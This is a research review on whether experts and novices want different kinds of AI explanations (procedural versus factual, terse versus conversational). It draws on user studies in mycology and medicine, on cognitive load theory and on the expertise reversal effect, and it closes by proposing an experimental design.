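*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people in Poland about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The model had learned from 61,069 real and artificial specimens and was right 99.97% of the time. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) lists the participants as 13 mushroom experts, 8 students with a background in data analysis, and 18 students of the humanities and social sciences. The experts included professional mycologists and keen amateurs, and most held official certificates in identifying mushrooms.

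Participants thought aloud as they went through slides of statistics, feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules. The rules came from Anchor, a method that looks for a short list of conditions that almost always lead the model to the same answer. One slide listed the features that make the model answer "edible" with 97.2% certainty.

When asked what they had learned from the charts about telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, all the experts replied that toxicity depends on the species. Their own method was to identify the species first, and they judged the slides against it. They abandoned charts that conflicted with what they knew. Some stopped interpreting the slides and talked about mushroom biology instead, either because they could not read a chart or because they thought it useless for identifying a species.

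This gives the claim some support because the experts thought in terms of a procedure. They might have preferred an explanation that followed the order of identification, but nobody offered them one. They asked mostly for facts, in the form of better data on habitat and each mushroom's visible features.

The students had little knowledge to compare the slides with, so they could understand the model only through the explanations. When they rearranged the slides, they put text and descriptions of mushroom features near the beginning. Most left the Anchor rules at the end as a summary, but four students from the humanities and social sciences moved them forward because they found them readable and useful. No student discarded them. These novices wanted facts first, as the claim predicts, but they also valued the Anchor rules, the explanation most like a checklist. Bobek and colleagues analysed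 the new slide orders only for students, so these can't be compared with experts' orders.

In the questionnaires, the experts rated the explanations as rather understandable, but in the interviews they mentioned feeling overwhelmed much more often than the students did.

### Text beside a chart

SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, splits a prediction into contributions from each input:

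$$f(x) = E[f(X)] + \sum_i \phi_i.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for one case, $E[f(X)]$ is its average prediction, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) applied the method to a model that predicts liver disease. The final prediction for one patient was 0.76. A high reading of the enzyme AST added 0.30 to the prediction, and the enzyme GGT added 0.20. Dwiyanti and colleagues had a language model add text to the usual bar chart of these contributions, explaining, for example, that AST is a liver enzyme and that a high level may indicate liver damage.

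Five laypeople and two doctors then rated how well they understood three versions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with text fitted to the medical context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

In interviews, the doctors said the text did no harm but they valued concise, focused explanations over elaborate ones. Dwiyanti and colleagues conclude that laypeople benefit most from the added context and that experts prefer brevity. The laypeople did gain more in absolute terms, 1.73 points against 0.95, but the doctors started closer to the top of the scale, and both groups gained about half of the points still available to them. The text printed in the paper also came from the program's setting for general readers, although the program has another for specialists. If the doctors rated that text,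 they may have wanted something shorter because it was written for other readers. The study included only two doctors, so the figures can only suggest a hypothesis.

A larger experiment suggests that doctors also want facts about their field. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood products before surgery. They accepted the system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with the result and a SHAP chart. Higher acceptance was associated with higher satisfaction and trust scores, although accepting advice isn't the same as preferring the explanation that comes with it.

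Evidence that non-specialists like plain prose is stronger. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared medical notes with a language model's explanations of them. They favoured the explanation in 70% of 270 responses and the original note in 21%. The preference varied by case, averaging 4.30 out of 5 for a note on post-COVID symptoms explained to adults and 3.41 for one on chronic migraine explained to teenagers. Like the claim itself, this comparison mixes content with style, because an explanation can add definitions and reasons as well as change the wording.

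### Conversational answers and template answers

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, came closer to isolating style. They took 20 excerpts from conversations in which people had questioned a program about a loan decision or a prediction of diabetes risk. The program had answered from templates, fixed sentences with gaps for the details. A GPT model wrote a second answer to each question, instructed to use only the information supplied and to sound conversational. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated both answers from 1 to 5. The experts were AI researchers and practitioners, not specialists in lending or medicine.

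| Average rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts and laypeople both preferred the conversational answers overall, by similar margins. On usefulness, the language model's advantage was 1.26 points among experts and 1.44 among laypeople. People who know AI well evidently like connected prose too, so a preference for it doesn't reliably identify novices.

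The experts rated the language model's answers as less correct than the templates, especially for SHAP explanations, where the average rating fell from 4.55 to 2.35. The language model had sometimes misread which direction on the chart counted as good. Laypeople rated its answers as slightly more accurate than the templates, but that difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.42$). They preferred its answers even for the SHAP explanations, some of which contained errors.

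Because of these errors, the rewriting changed content as well as style. The experiment best separates the two for explanations that drew on domain knowledge, whose facts were already in the prompt as plain text. Both groups rated the two versions of these explanations about equally accurate.

The accuracy ratings are unreliable. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, alpha for factual correctness was only 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople. Their significance test also treats the expert ratings, about 125 in total, as independent, although they came from nine people. *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* avoids part of this problem by not reporting non-experts' average ratings, on the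 ground that non-experts could not judge whether an explanation was correct.

### What clinicians ask for

The best recent support for the part of the claim about experts is a Dutch study, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), which reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians emphasised how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the AI experts paid more attention to technical characteristics and performance figures. In this report's terms, the clinicians wanted procedural explanations in the sense of instructions, and the AI experts offered facts about the system.

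However, this comparison covered two kinds of expert and no novices. A patient who reads "Review the metformin dose" may want to know what to do next just as much as her doctor does. Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians' needs varied with their role and clinical setting, so a single preference for all domain experts is unlikely.

Other clinicians have asked for facts. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews that Cai and colleagues (2019) held with pathologists about a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know how cautious the tool's decisions were and what kind of data its developers had trained it on, neither of which they could have learned from a list of the steps behind one diagnosis.

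Clinicians are also particular about rule-based explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals commented on SHAP diagrams, tables of counterfactuals and Anchor rules. The table shows how many remarks they made about the diagrams and the rules.

| Remarks | SHAP: positive | SHAP: negative | Anchor: positive | Anchor: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 16 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
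| Completeness | 12 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 12 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The professionals found the rules fairly easy to act on but often thought them incomplete or wrong, and some could not tell where the thresholds came from. Unlike MYCIN's rules, Anchor's come from patterns in a model's behaviour and may not match anything clinicians were taught. So an if-then format doesn't make an explanation resemble a field's accepted method. The mushroom students had liked the same kind of rule, perhaps because they had no method to compare it with.

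Clinical users may also rank explanations differently depending on what researchers ask. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten participants assessed explanations for a system that stages cancer, or classifies how far it has spread. The most procedural explanation, a general account of how the algorithm works, did best on usefulness, with ratings clustered around "very useful", while feature attribution had a median of only 3.5 out of 5. But when participants rated how likely they were to adopt the system, feature attribution had the highest median, at 5, and the account of the algorithm had the lowest, at 4.

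A clinical scenario study from November 2026 compared physicians with patient proxies, people who stand in for patients. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, and the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Causes are facts, so the shared result goes against the idea that experts leave facts to novices. The difference between the groups also fits that idea poorly. A counterfactual such as "with a lower blood pressure, your risk would have been moderate" states a fact, but it also hints at what a patient could do. If the patient proxies liked counterfactuals for that reason, it was the novices who wanted something to act on.

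### Purpose, AI expertise and surprise

Experts and novices often have different purposes, and this, rather than their knowledge of the field, may be why they ask for different things. An expert may want to audit an output (check whether it is sound), while a novice wants to learn from it. In the mushroom interviews, for example, the mycologists used the charts to inspect the data behind the model, while the students tried to understand the charts themselves. Physicians have a further reason to audit outputs because they are ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to patients, as Mansi and Riedl (2025) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*.

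There is some evidence that people's preferences change with the situation even when their expertise doesn't, as we would expect if purpose matters. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants rated several types of explanation in different scenarios and gave complete explanations the highest ratings overall. In the loan scenario, though, they preferred a contrast with another outcome and a counterfactual about the job and income that would have secured the loan. In a driving scenario, a contrast between last night's snow and the usual clear journey was rated about as highly as the complete explanation. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and a late driver wants to know what was unusual about the trip, whether or not they are experts in lending or traffic.

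An expert's purpose can call for facts rather than steps. A mycologist who audits a classifier wants facts about its data, while a physician who must act on a recommendation wants instructions. If purpose determines which kind of explanation people want, domain experts should disagree among themselves, as the pathologists and the Dutch clinicians seem to do.

AI expertise is another possible cause. In the mushroom study, the two student groups were both outsiders to mycology but differed in technical training. The technical students found the explanations rather understandable, while the others found them rather incomprehensible. Ratings of clarity therefore depended partly on technical background, whereas mainly the mycologists tested the model against real mushrooms. A study that compares doctors with AI researchers, or AI researchers with the public, cannot separate the effects of AI expertise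 from those of subject expertise.

People without AI expertise also want to know more about a system than the claim implies. *Better Together?* (2024), which draws on work with AI novices, recommends covering a system's data, technical details, usage and context, with adjustable levels of complexity for the technical parts. Information about usage is at least partly procedural. The paper also recommends an option for simple language, which is a matter of style and could apply to all of these topics.

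The evidence on surprising outputs comes mainly from *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (Riveiro and Thill, 2022). Riveiro and Thill gave participants scenarios about a program that classifies texts and asked which explanation they would want. When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. Those who did want one preferred what Riveiro and Thill call a factual explanation, which identifies the features of the input that led to the output. When the output was unexpected, participants tended to prefer a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system works internally and is close to a reasoning trace.

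Experts could appear to prefer procedural explanations more than novices do, even if their preferences were identical, because outputs surprised them more often. Suppose that 60% of people want a procedural explanation when an output surprises them, and 20% when it doesn't. If the outputs in an experiment surprise experts half the time and novices a tenth of the time, then 40% of the experts' requests will be for procedural explanations (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%), against 24% of the novices' (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%). It is plausible that experts are surprised more often, because someone who knows the field has firmer expectations.

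The mycologists' behaviour fits this reading only in part. They dropped charts that contradicted their knowledge, although on this reading surprise should have made them look harder. But ten of the thirteen guessed at how the model had assigned mushrooms to species or how better data could improve it. They were curious about the mechanism, and the slides may not have satisfied that curiosity.

Maruf and colleagues designed explanations for cases where a model's prediction conflicts with what readers would expect from background information. In two user studies, people generally preferred explanations that contrasted the predicted outcome with an alternative. Such contrasts are factual explanations, so a surprised reader does not always need a procedural one.

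A person's purpose and whether the output surprises them explain more of this evidence than a fixed preference for steps or facts does, because they can explain why preferences shift within a group. AI expertise explains less about the choice between steps and facts, but it may well explain why AI researchers noticed errors that laypeople missed. None of the experiments here varied purpose, surprise and AI expertise while also comparing domain experts with novices, so the relative importance of these three factors is still a guess.

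### How the question changes the answer

The explanations people say they want depend on how researchers ask. Riveiro and Thill let some participants choose from a list and asked others to describe the explanation they wanted in their own words, and the two methods gave different preferences. A list may suggest options people would not have thought to request, or leave out the one they wanted.

Experts do not always like to receive the kinds of explanations they write. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts wrote explanations of diagnoses and also rated ones that a program had generated. They often explained a diagnosis by ruling out others, yet they gave low scores to generated explanations of that type. They also combined several patterns of argument and objected to seeing the same types of argument for every case.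 They suggested more detail for less experienced doctors, though those doctors might disagree that they need it.

Experiments that make people choose one type of explanation can hide the fact that they want several. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 18 nurses and physicians said they wanted to see more than one type together. A clinician who chooses the procedural explanation in an experiment may want the factual one almost as much.

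Two studies of healthcare professionals' trust in AI differ on the relative importance of explainability. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six professionals and surveyed 41. The professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, but still consistently asked for explanations. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, had 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rate their trust in 16 imagined systems and inferred from the ratings which features mattered. Explainability had a large effect (0.63) and stated accuracy a small one (0.10).

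The results do not strictly contradict each other, because clinical validation involves more than a stated accuracy figure. But they suggest that asking people what matters to them can give a different picture from varying that factor and observing their ratings. Demographic information also predicted very little of the variation in the Spanish professionals' initial trust (an $R^2$ of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Trust is not the same as a preference for procedural or factual explanations, but this result suggests that labels such as "senior physician" may not predict that preference well either.

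### An experiment that separates content from style

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports tests with the general public and medical students on explanations of QCancer, a tool that predicts cancer risk. The researchers showed explanations from SHAP as charts, and explanations from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, as both charts and text. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1 overall, but when the researchers separated the formats, only the Occlusion-1 text beat the SHAP charts. The advantage seems to have come from the text format rather than the content of the explanations. The researchers did not test a text version of SHAP, so they could not check whether putting SHAP into words would have helped as much.

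For facts and steps, the equivalent experiment needs all four metformin texts from the first table in this report, and it needs them for many cases, so that one badly written text cannot decide the result. Let $P$ be ½ for steps and −½ for facts, let $C$ be ½ for conversational style and −½ for terse style, and let $E$ be 1 for a domain expert and 0 for a novice. A simple model of how much someone likes a text is

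$$u = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 PC + E(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 P + \gamma_2 C + \gamma_3 PC) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The two important numbers are $\gamma_1$, which measures how much more experts than novices favour steps, and $\gamma_2$, which does the same for conversational style. The claim predicts that $\gamma_1$ is positive and $\gamma_2$ is negative.

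An experiment with only terse steps and conversational facts can measure how much more experts than novices favour the terse steps. In this model, that difference equals $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$, so the experiment cannot estimate either number separately. If the difference is 2 points, experts may especially like steps ($\gamma_1 = 2$, $\gamma_2 = 0$), or the groups may agree about content while novices especially like conversational prose ($\gamma_1 = 0$, $\gamma_2 = -2$). The experimenter can tell these cases apart by testing all four texts.

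The terse and conversational texts must contain the same statements, and pharmacists who don't know the hypothesis should check this. All the procedural texts should describe the accepted method, because including reasoning traces or software instructions would make "procedural" ambiguous again. Conversational texts will still tend to be longer, so the experimenter should record reading time and include some longer terse texts and some shorter conversational ones.

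The participants could be physicians and newly diagnosed patients, with some in each group who have worked in AI and some who have not. The experimenter would randomly assign each person either to check the advice or to learn enough to understand the next case alone. To control surprise, participants would first read a short note on what usually happens in such cases and predict the advice. The program's advice would then match the prediction in half of the cases and contradict it in the other half. Before seeing any explanation, participants would write down what they wanted to know. They would then choose between texts, with "both" as an option, and rate each one.

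The sample would have to be much larger than those in most of these studies. Suppose the experimenter averages each person's preference for steps over facts across styles. The experiment then needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between experts and novices. Testing whether the assigned purpose changes that difference by the same amount takes about 128 people in each of four combinations of group and purpose, or 512 in all. Recruiting 256 physicians would be expensive, but a smaller experiment that gave everyone the same purpose could still estimate $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. If $\gamma_1$ were near zero and $\gamma_2$ clearly negative, a designer could give both groups the same content and change only the wording.

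## Why expertise might change the explanation a person wants

Experts and novices can ask for different explanations because they have different purposes or are surprised by different things, even if knowing a field has no direct effect on what they want. Two theories propose a direct effect. On a popular reading of Bloom's revised taxonomy, people learn facts before procedures and want explanations that match the stage they have reached. Cognitive load theory is based on the small capacity of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about.

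### Bloom's taxonomy as a ladder of readers

Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo (2022), in *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)*, sort users directly by the taxonomy. They propose a system that uses counterfactuals to explain decisions to novices and domain experts. They define a novice as someone who knows little about the field, AI or the explanation system, and place novices at a lower cognitive level than experts. Both groups see the same explanation and say whether it satisfies them. A dissatisfied novice gets a tutorial on the terms and concepts involved, and a tool for changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. A dissatisfied expert would mainly use the tool.

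The system classifies the explanation using both users' answers. If both are satisfied, the explanation suits general use, and if only the expert is, it counts as specialised. If only the novice is satisfied, the system treats the explanation as invalid, because the expert may have noticed an error. This rule is sensible because the laypeople tested by Feustel and colleagues preferred conversational answers even when some contained mistakes. But Suffian and colleagues present a design without any user data, so they assume rather than show that novices stand lower on the taxonomy.

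Their framework also gives little support to the idea that procedural explanations are for experts. It has three levels (knowledge, comprehension and application), each with a list of questions that users might ask. At the knowledge level, the lowest, users ask what the terms mean and also how the system makes its decision, which is a request for a procedural explanation. At the application level, the highest, they ask what would happen if an input changed.

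A more basic objection is that the taxonomy classifies learning goals, not people. Any of the 24 cells in Krathwohl's grid can describe what a person needs at a given moment. For example, a physician who has forgotten whether the metformin cut-off is 30 or 35 needs to remember a fact, while her patient needs to evaluate whether to stay on the drug.

Suppose we rank people by the taxonomy's six cognitive processes anyway. Steps mainly help with applying, which is only the third process, below analysing, evaluating and creating. They would suit someone in the middle of the ranking, such as a trainee who understands the facts and now has to carry out the procedure. A reader at the top would want to judge the advice, which requires criteria and evidence. These are mostly conceptual knowledge and so fall under factual explanations. A strict ranking would therefore match both novices and experts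 with factual explanations, and trainees with procedural ones.

### Depth instead of rank

Buschmeier and colleagues use the taxonomy more carefully, linking factual and conceptual knowledge to comprehension, and procedural knowledge to enabledness. In their model, a novice becomes an expert by going from shallow to deep in both, rather than by moving from facts to procedures.

The model also draws on de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler's work on the quality of knowledge. They describe shallow procedural knowledge as rules or recipes, and deep procedural knowledge as actions whose meaning the person understands. A numbered list of steps is shallow on its own, but an expert may be able to use it well because she can supply the meaning herself.

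Experts also seem to separate facts and procedures less than novices do. Buschmeier and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Chi and colleagues, in which experts grouped problems by the abstract method used to solve them, such as a major principle of physics, while novices grouped them by the things mentioned in them. Naming the principle is often enough to remind such an expert of the method. Likewise, a physician who reads "moderate renal impairment" may think at once of reviewing the dose, although the phrase only states a fact.

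Some people have a lot of procedural knowledge but little factual knowledge, or the reverse. Examples in the model include a self-taught programmer who writes correct loops without formal training in logic, and a person who knows a great deal about fibres and spinning wheels but can't judge how much twist the yarn needs. Neither is easy to place on a single scale from novice to expert. If people want what they lack, the programmer would ask for facts and the spinner for steps, so we would learn little about which explanation to give them by asking how expert they are overall.

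### Working memory and schemas

Cognitive load theory makes more specific predictions because it describes a mechanism. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, sets out its main assumptions. Long-term memory is effectively unlimited, but working memory can handle only a few new elements at a time, commonly estimated at about four. People get round this limit with schemas, organised structures in long-term memory that let them treat many elements as one. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the example that someone who already knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can easily work out 25 × 25 × 4 in their head.

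A text is harder to understand when the reader must consider more of its elements together. The theory calls this element interactivity, and it affects difficulty more than the total number of elements does. Someone learning a foreign language can memorise vocabulary one word at a time. Grammar is harder because the learner has to keep track of nouns, verbs and modifiers at once to see how they fit together.

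The theory distinguishes two main kinds of cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from connecting the elements that a person must understand to reach a goal. Extraneous load comes from effort that doesn't serve the goal, such as looking back and forth between a diagram and a caption on another page. They compete for the same capacity, so a person can cope only while

$$L_{\text{intrinsic}} + L_{\text{extraneous}} \le C,$$

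where $C$ is the capacity of working memory. Kalyuga's 2007 review also discusses germane load, which is useful extra effort such as explaining a solution to oneself, but admits that it is sometimes hard to separate from intrinsic load. His later account has only the two kinds.

Two findings from this research matter most for explanations. Beginners usually learn more from studying solved problems than from trying to solve the same problems unaided, which is called the worked-example effect. Without a schema, a beginner searches by trial and error, which uses up working memory and teaches little. People also learn less when a text repeats something they could have understood without the repetition, because they still have to process the repetition and match it to the original. This is called the redundancy effect.

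### Counting what a reader has to hold in mind

The metformin steps show how the same text can demand much more effort from some readers than from others. The third step is the hardest because the reader has to weigh the benefit and risk of continuing the drug when the eGFR is between 30 and 44. The table lists what the reader needs for that decision.

| Element | Novice | Physician |
|---|---|---|
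| The eGFR describes how well the kidneys filter | 1 | |
| A lower value is worse | 1 | |
| This patient's value is 38 | 1 | |
| Below 30 means stop | 1 | |
| 30–44 means weigh benefit and risk | 1 | |
| What the drug does for diabetes | 1 | |
| What the risk is | 1 | |
| All of the above, as one schema | | 1 |
| How much this patient gains from the drug | 1 | 1 |
| How exposed this patient is to the risk | 1 | 1 |
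| Total | 9 | 3 |

Nine elements are well over the usual estimate of capacity, and three are within it. The count is only a rough guide, since the theory has no fixed rule for what counts as one element. A novice can also reduce the load by checking 38 against 30, finding that the first rule doesn't apply and forgetting it. The other steps are lighter. A reader needs only the value, the limit and the action to follow "below 30, stop".

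The steps also leave out what the risk is, so a novice who doesn't already know it can't complete the third step, however much working memory they have.

Facts can be just as demanding as steps. To understand why metformin is risky for this patient, a novice has to connect six statements: the kidneys remove the drug, this patient's kidneys filter less than they should, the drug can build up, the drug makes the liver take up less lactate, too much lactate means too much acid, and the drug is too dangerous to use when the filtration rate is below 30. A reader can follow steps one at a time and forget each one once it is done, but a causal explanation makes sense only when the reader sees how its parts connect. Cognitive load theory therefore gives no general reason to expect novices to find facts easier than steps.

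One remedy is to present the elements separately before showing how they interact. Kalyuga reports that Pollock and colleagues found this improved novices' results on questions with high element interactivity by 0.86 standard deviations. For more knowledgeable learners, the difference was only 0.11. The same method could apply to either kind of metformin text.

### The expertise reversal effect

If schemas replace the guidance that beginners need, guidance should become less useful as people learn. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. In its full form, guidance that helps novices makes more knowledgeable learners do worse than they would without it.

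*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) describes an experiment by Kalyuga and Sweller (2004) that tested whether the benefit of worked solutions depends on what students already know. Forty-two Year 9 students at a Catholic girls' school in Sydney took a test in coordinate geometry, and Kalyuga and Sweller split them at the median into a more and a less knowledgeable group. Within each group, they randomly assigned some students to solve eight problems on their own and the others to work through the same eight problems with full step-by-step solutions to the odd-numbered ones. All the students then took a final test.

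Among the less knowledgeable students, those with worked solutions did significantly better. Among the more knowledgeable, those who had solved every problem themselves did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows this result alongside others from Kalyuga's review. Each figure is the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, and a positive number means the students with more support did better.

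| Comparison | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or problem solving: coordinate geometry | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Worked examples or problem solving: programs for relay circuits | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problem solving: equations for relay circuits | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Wiring diagram with or without text: operation and troubleshooting | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Word definitions within the text or in a glossary | 1.08 | −0.79 |

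In every row, the extra support is less helpful to people who know more, but it doesn't always become harmful. In the experiment on programs for relay circuits, worked examples still had a small advantage after training. In the experiment on equations, the trainees already knew something about the subject and had no clear need of examples at the start. Individual figures are also imprecise. The −0.36, for example, comes from 21 students split between two conditions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.2 to 0.5.

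A meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with high support than with low support, while learners with more knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations better with low support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

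However, these experiments use "expert" very loosely. Kalyuga points out that the word usually describes how a person compares with others on a narrow task, not professional expertise. The experts in coordinate geometry were schoolgirls who had scored above the median. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), which tested 93 students learning statistics, the "experts" had only read an introduction with added examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared on a test of transfer (using knowledge in new problems) but not on a test of retention. It is an open question whether a cardiologist with twenty years' practice reacts to an explanation as these students did.

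The closest evidence on real specialists comes from a study of people reading Shakespeare. Oksa and colleagues (2010) gave participants extracts from the plays, with or without a modern translation and notes beside each line. Novices learned more with the notes, but highly skilled Shakespeareans did better with the original text alone, and those who had the notes reported a higher cognitive load. According to Kalyuga, these experts couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the play.

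### Why the theory can predict the opposite of the claim

A worked example is a procedural explanation. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues describe it as a problem with a procedure for solving it, usually in steps, so that learners can study and imitate an expert's solution. If worked examples help novices most and can burden people who know more, then novices should benefit from procedural explanations and experts should do without them, which is the opposite of the claim under examination.

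The conflict is less direct than it looks, because these experiments compare worked examples with unaided problem solving. They are good evidence that novices do better with steps than with no help, but they don't compare steps with facts. Facts can become redundant too. The definitions in the last row of the table are factual explanations, and university students understood the text better when the definitions were in a separate glossary.

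The theory is really about how much of an explanation the reader already knows, and a little algebra makes this clearer. Let $k$ be the share of its statements that are already familiar. Suppose each new statement is worth $b$ to the reader and each familiar one costs $c$ in wasted attention. The average value of a statement is then

$$V = b(1-k) - ck,$$

which turns negative when $k$ exceeds $b/(b+c)$. If a new statement is worth 3 and a familiar one costs 1, the explanation becomes a nuisance once more than three-quarters of it is familiar.

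For a physician who knows all the facts in the metformin text, $k$ is 1 and the value of the facts is −1. She also knows four of the five steps, but not the daily maximum of 1,000 mg, which differs between countries. For the steps, $k$ is 0.8 and the value is −0.2, so she would choose them over the facts, though she might prefer to read neither. Suppose a reasoning trace has three statements, and she already knows only that an eGFR of 38 falls in the band from 30 to 44. She couldn't have known which laboratory result the program read or which rule it used, so $k$ is one-third and the value is about 1.7.

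If these assumptions hold, experts prefer procedural explanations when they don't already know the steps. They are likely to be unfamiliar with the steps in a reasoning trace or a local rule, but unlikely to be unfamiliar with a method they have used for years. This preference would fit the insolvency experiment by Arnold and colleagues, in which experts opened more procedural explanations than novices did, as well as more of the explanations that came after the recommendation.

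The theory gives more support to the claim's other half, about conversational style. Kalyuga describes an experiment by McNamara and colleagues (1996), who added explanations to a science text to make it more coherent. On questions that required inference or problem solving, readers who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller version, while knowledgeable readers did better with the sparse one. The fuller version helped both groups on questions about what the text stated directly. Connected prose may therefore suit novices because it supplies links that experts can make themselves. But the added explanations changed the content as well as the style, and McNamara and colleagues had a different interpretation, that gaps in a text make knowledgeable readers process it more actively.

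These findings concern what people learn, and people may not choose the explanation that teaches them most. Still, some results suggest that people notice and dislike redundancy. In several experiments, knowledgeable learners rated the versions with less explanation as easier to process. Nückles and colleagues (2010) gave psychology students prompts to help them write learning journals. The prompts helped at first, but later in the term the students who still received them were less motivated and put in less effort than those who wrote without prompts. If physicians react the same way, they will stop opening explanations that tell them what they already know, whether those contain facts or steps.

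Another worry is that the theory can explain almost any result. Kalyuga's claim that the same effort can be essential for a novice and extraneous for an expert is plausible, but it lets a researcher choose the label after seeing who did better. An online summary of Sweller, Ayres and colleagues' *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003) raises a similar doubt about why beginners gain little from imagining the steps of a solution. Sweller and colleagues attribute this to an overloaded working memory, but the summary suggests that beginners may not know enough to imagine the steps at all. In a fair test, researchers would measure what people know, use that to predict which explanation will overload or bore them, and only then look at the results.

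### Facts to make sense of steps, and steps to check an answer

The claim and the theory may both be right if novices and experts use explanations for different things. A novice may ask for facts because he needs them to understand the steps. The algebra above leaves this out because it assumes that the reader can use every new statement. "Weigh the benefit and risk" is new to a patient with no medical knowledge, but he can't use it until he learns what the benefit and risk are. He may well want the steps after that. The experiment by Smedley and colleagues fits this account, since factual explanations improved accounting students' problem solving and procedural explanations had no clear effect.

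A recent experiment supports the related idea that people need to connect different kinds of content before they can act on it. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained assistants explained the board game *Quarto!* to people who had never played it. Players try to complete a row of four pieces that share a property, such as height or colour, but each player's opponent chooses the piece they place. Some participants heard mainly about the pieces and rules, some mainly about goals and strategy, and some heard an explanation that connected the two. All 104 people in the analysis then answered questions about the game (comprehension) and chose moves in pictured situations (enabledness).

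Terfloth and colleagues expected rules to improve comprehension and strategy to improve enabledness, but the participants given rules and those given strategy did about equally well on both. The connected explanation produced better enabledness than the other two combined, by a little under half a standard deviation ($p = 0.03$), but made no clear difference to comprehension. The enabledness result is fragile, because it loses significance when the analysis includes two participants who failed an attention check ($p = 0.11$), and the questions on enabledness did not measure it very consistently. Rules and strategy also don't correspond neatly to facts and steps. Still, the experiment counts against the assumption, made by the ladder reading of Bloom's taxonomy, that each kind of content matches one kind of understanding.

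General facts are of little use to an expert who only wants to check an output. If the decision aid has read the eGFR from another patient's record, the general statements about kidneys, metformin and lactate in a factual explanation are still true, so a physician could agree with all of them and miss the mistake. A trace that includes the laboratory result and its date lets her check the data used, provided it reports the steps the program really took.

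Whether comparing an explanation with one's own reasoning is wasted effort depends on the task. The Shakespeareans were trying to understand the play, so comparing the notes with their own readings was extraneous load. But when a physician responsible for a prescription checks a program's output, comparing its reasoning with her own is the task. We may therefore learn little from the expertise reversal effect about experts who are auditing an output, since almost all of the evidence for it comes from people who were trying to learn.

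This account and the original claim lead to different predictions. A physician who wants to learn about a new drug should ask for facts, like any other learner. A patient who suspects that the program used an old blood test should ask for steps, even if he knows nothing about medicine. Experts should also welcome more explanation when a case is difficult even for them. An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2006) on teaching the gas laws, which Kalyuga also reviews, offers a hint of this. When the simulation dealt with two quantities at a time, added pictures helped students with little knowledge of science and hindered those with more. When it dealt with all three at once, the pictures helped both groups.

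### When experts can no longer state the steps

In his ACT theory, John Anderson named the shift from stated instructions to skill through practice "knowledge compilation", after the way a computer translates a program into a form it can run quickly. Buschmeier and colleagues describe compilation as a combination of composition, in which several steps merge into one, and proceduralization, in which the person no longer consults the stated rule before acting.

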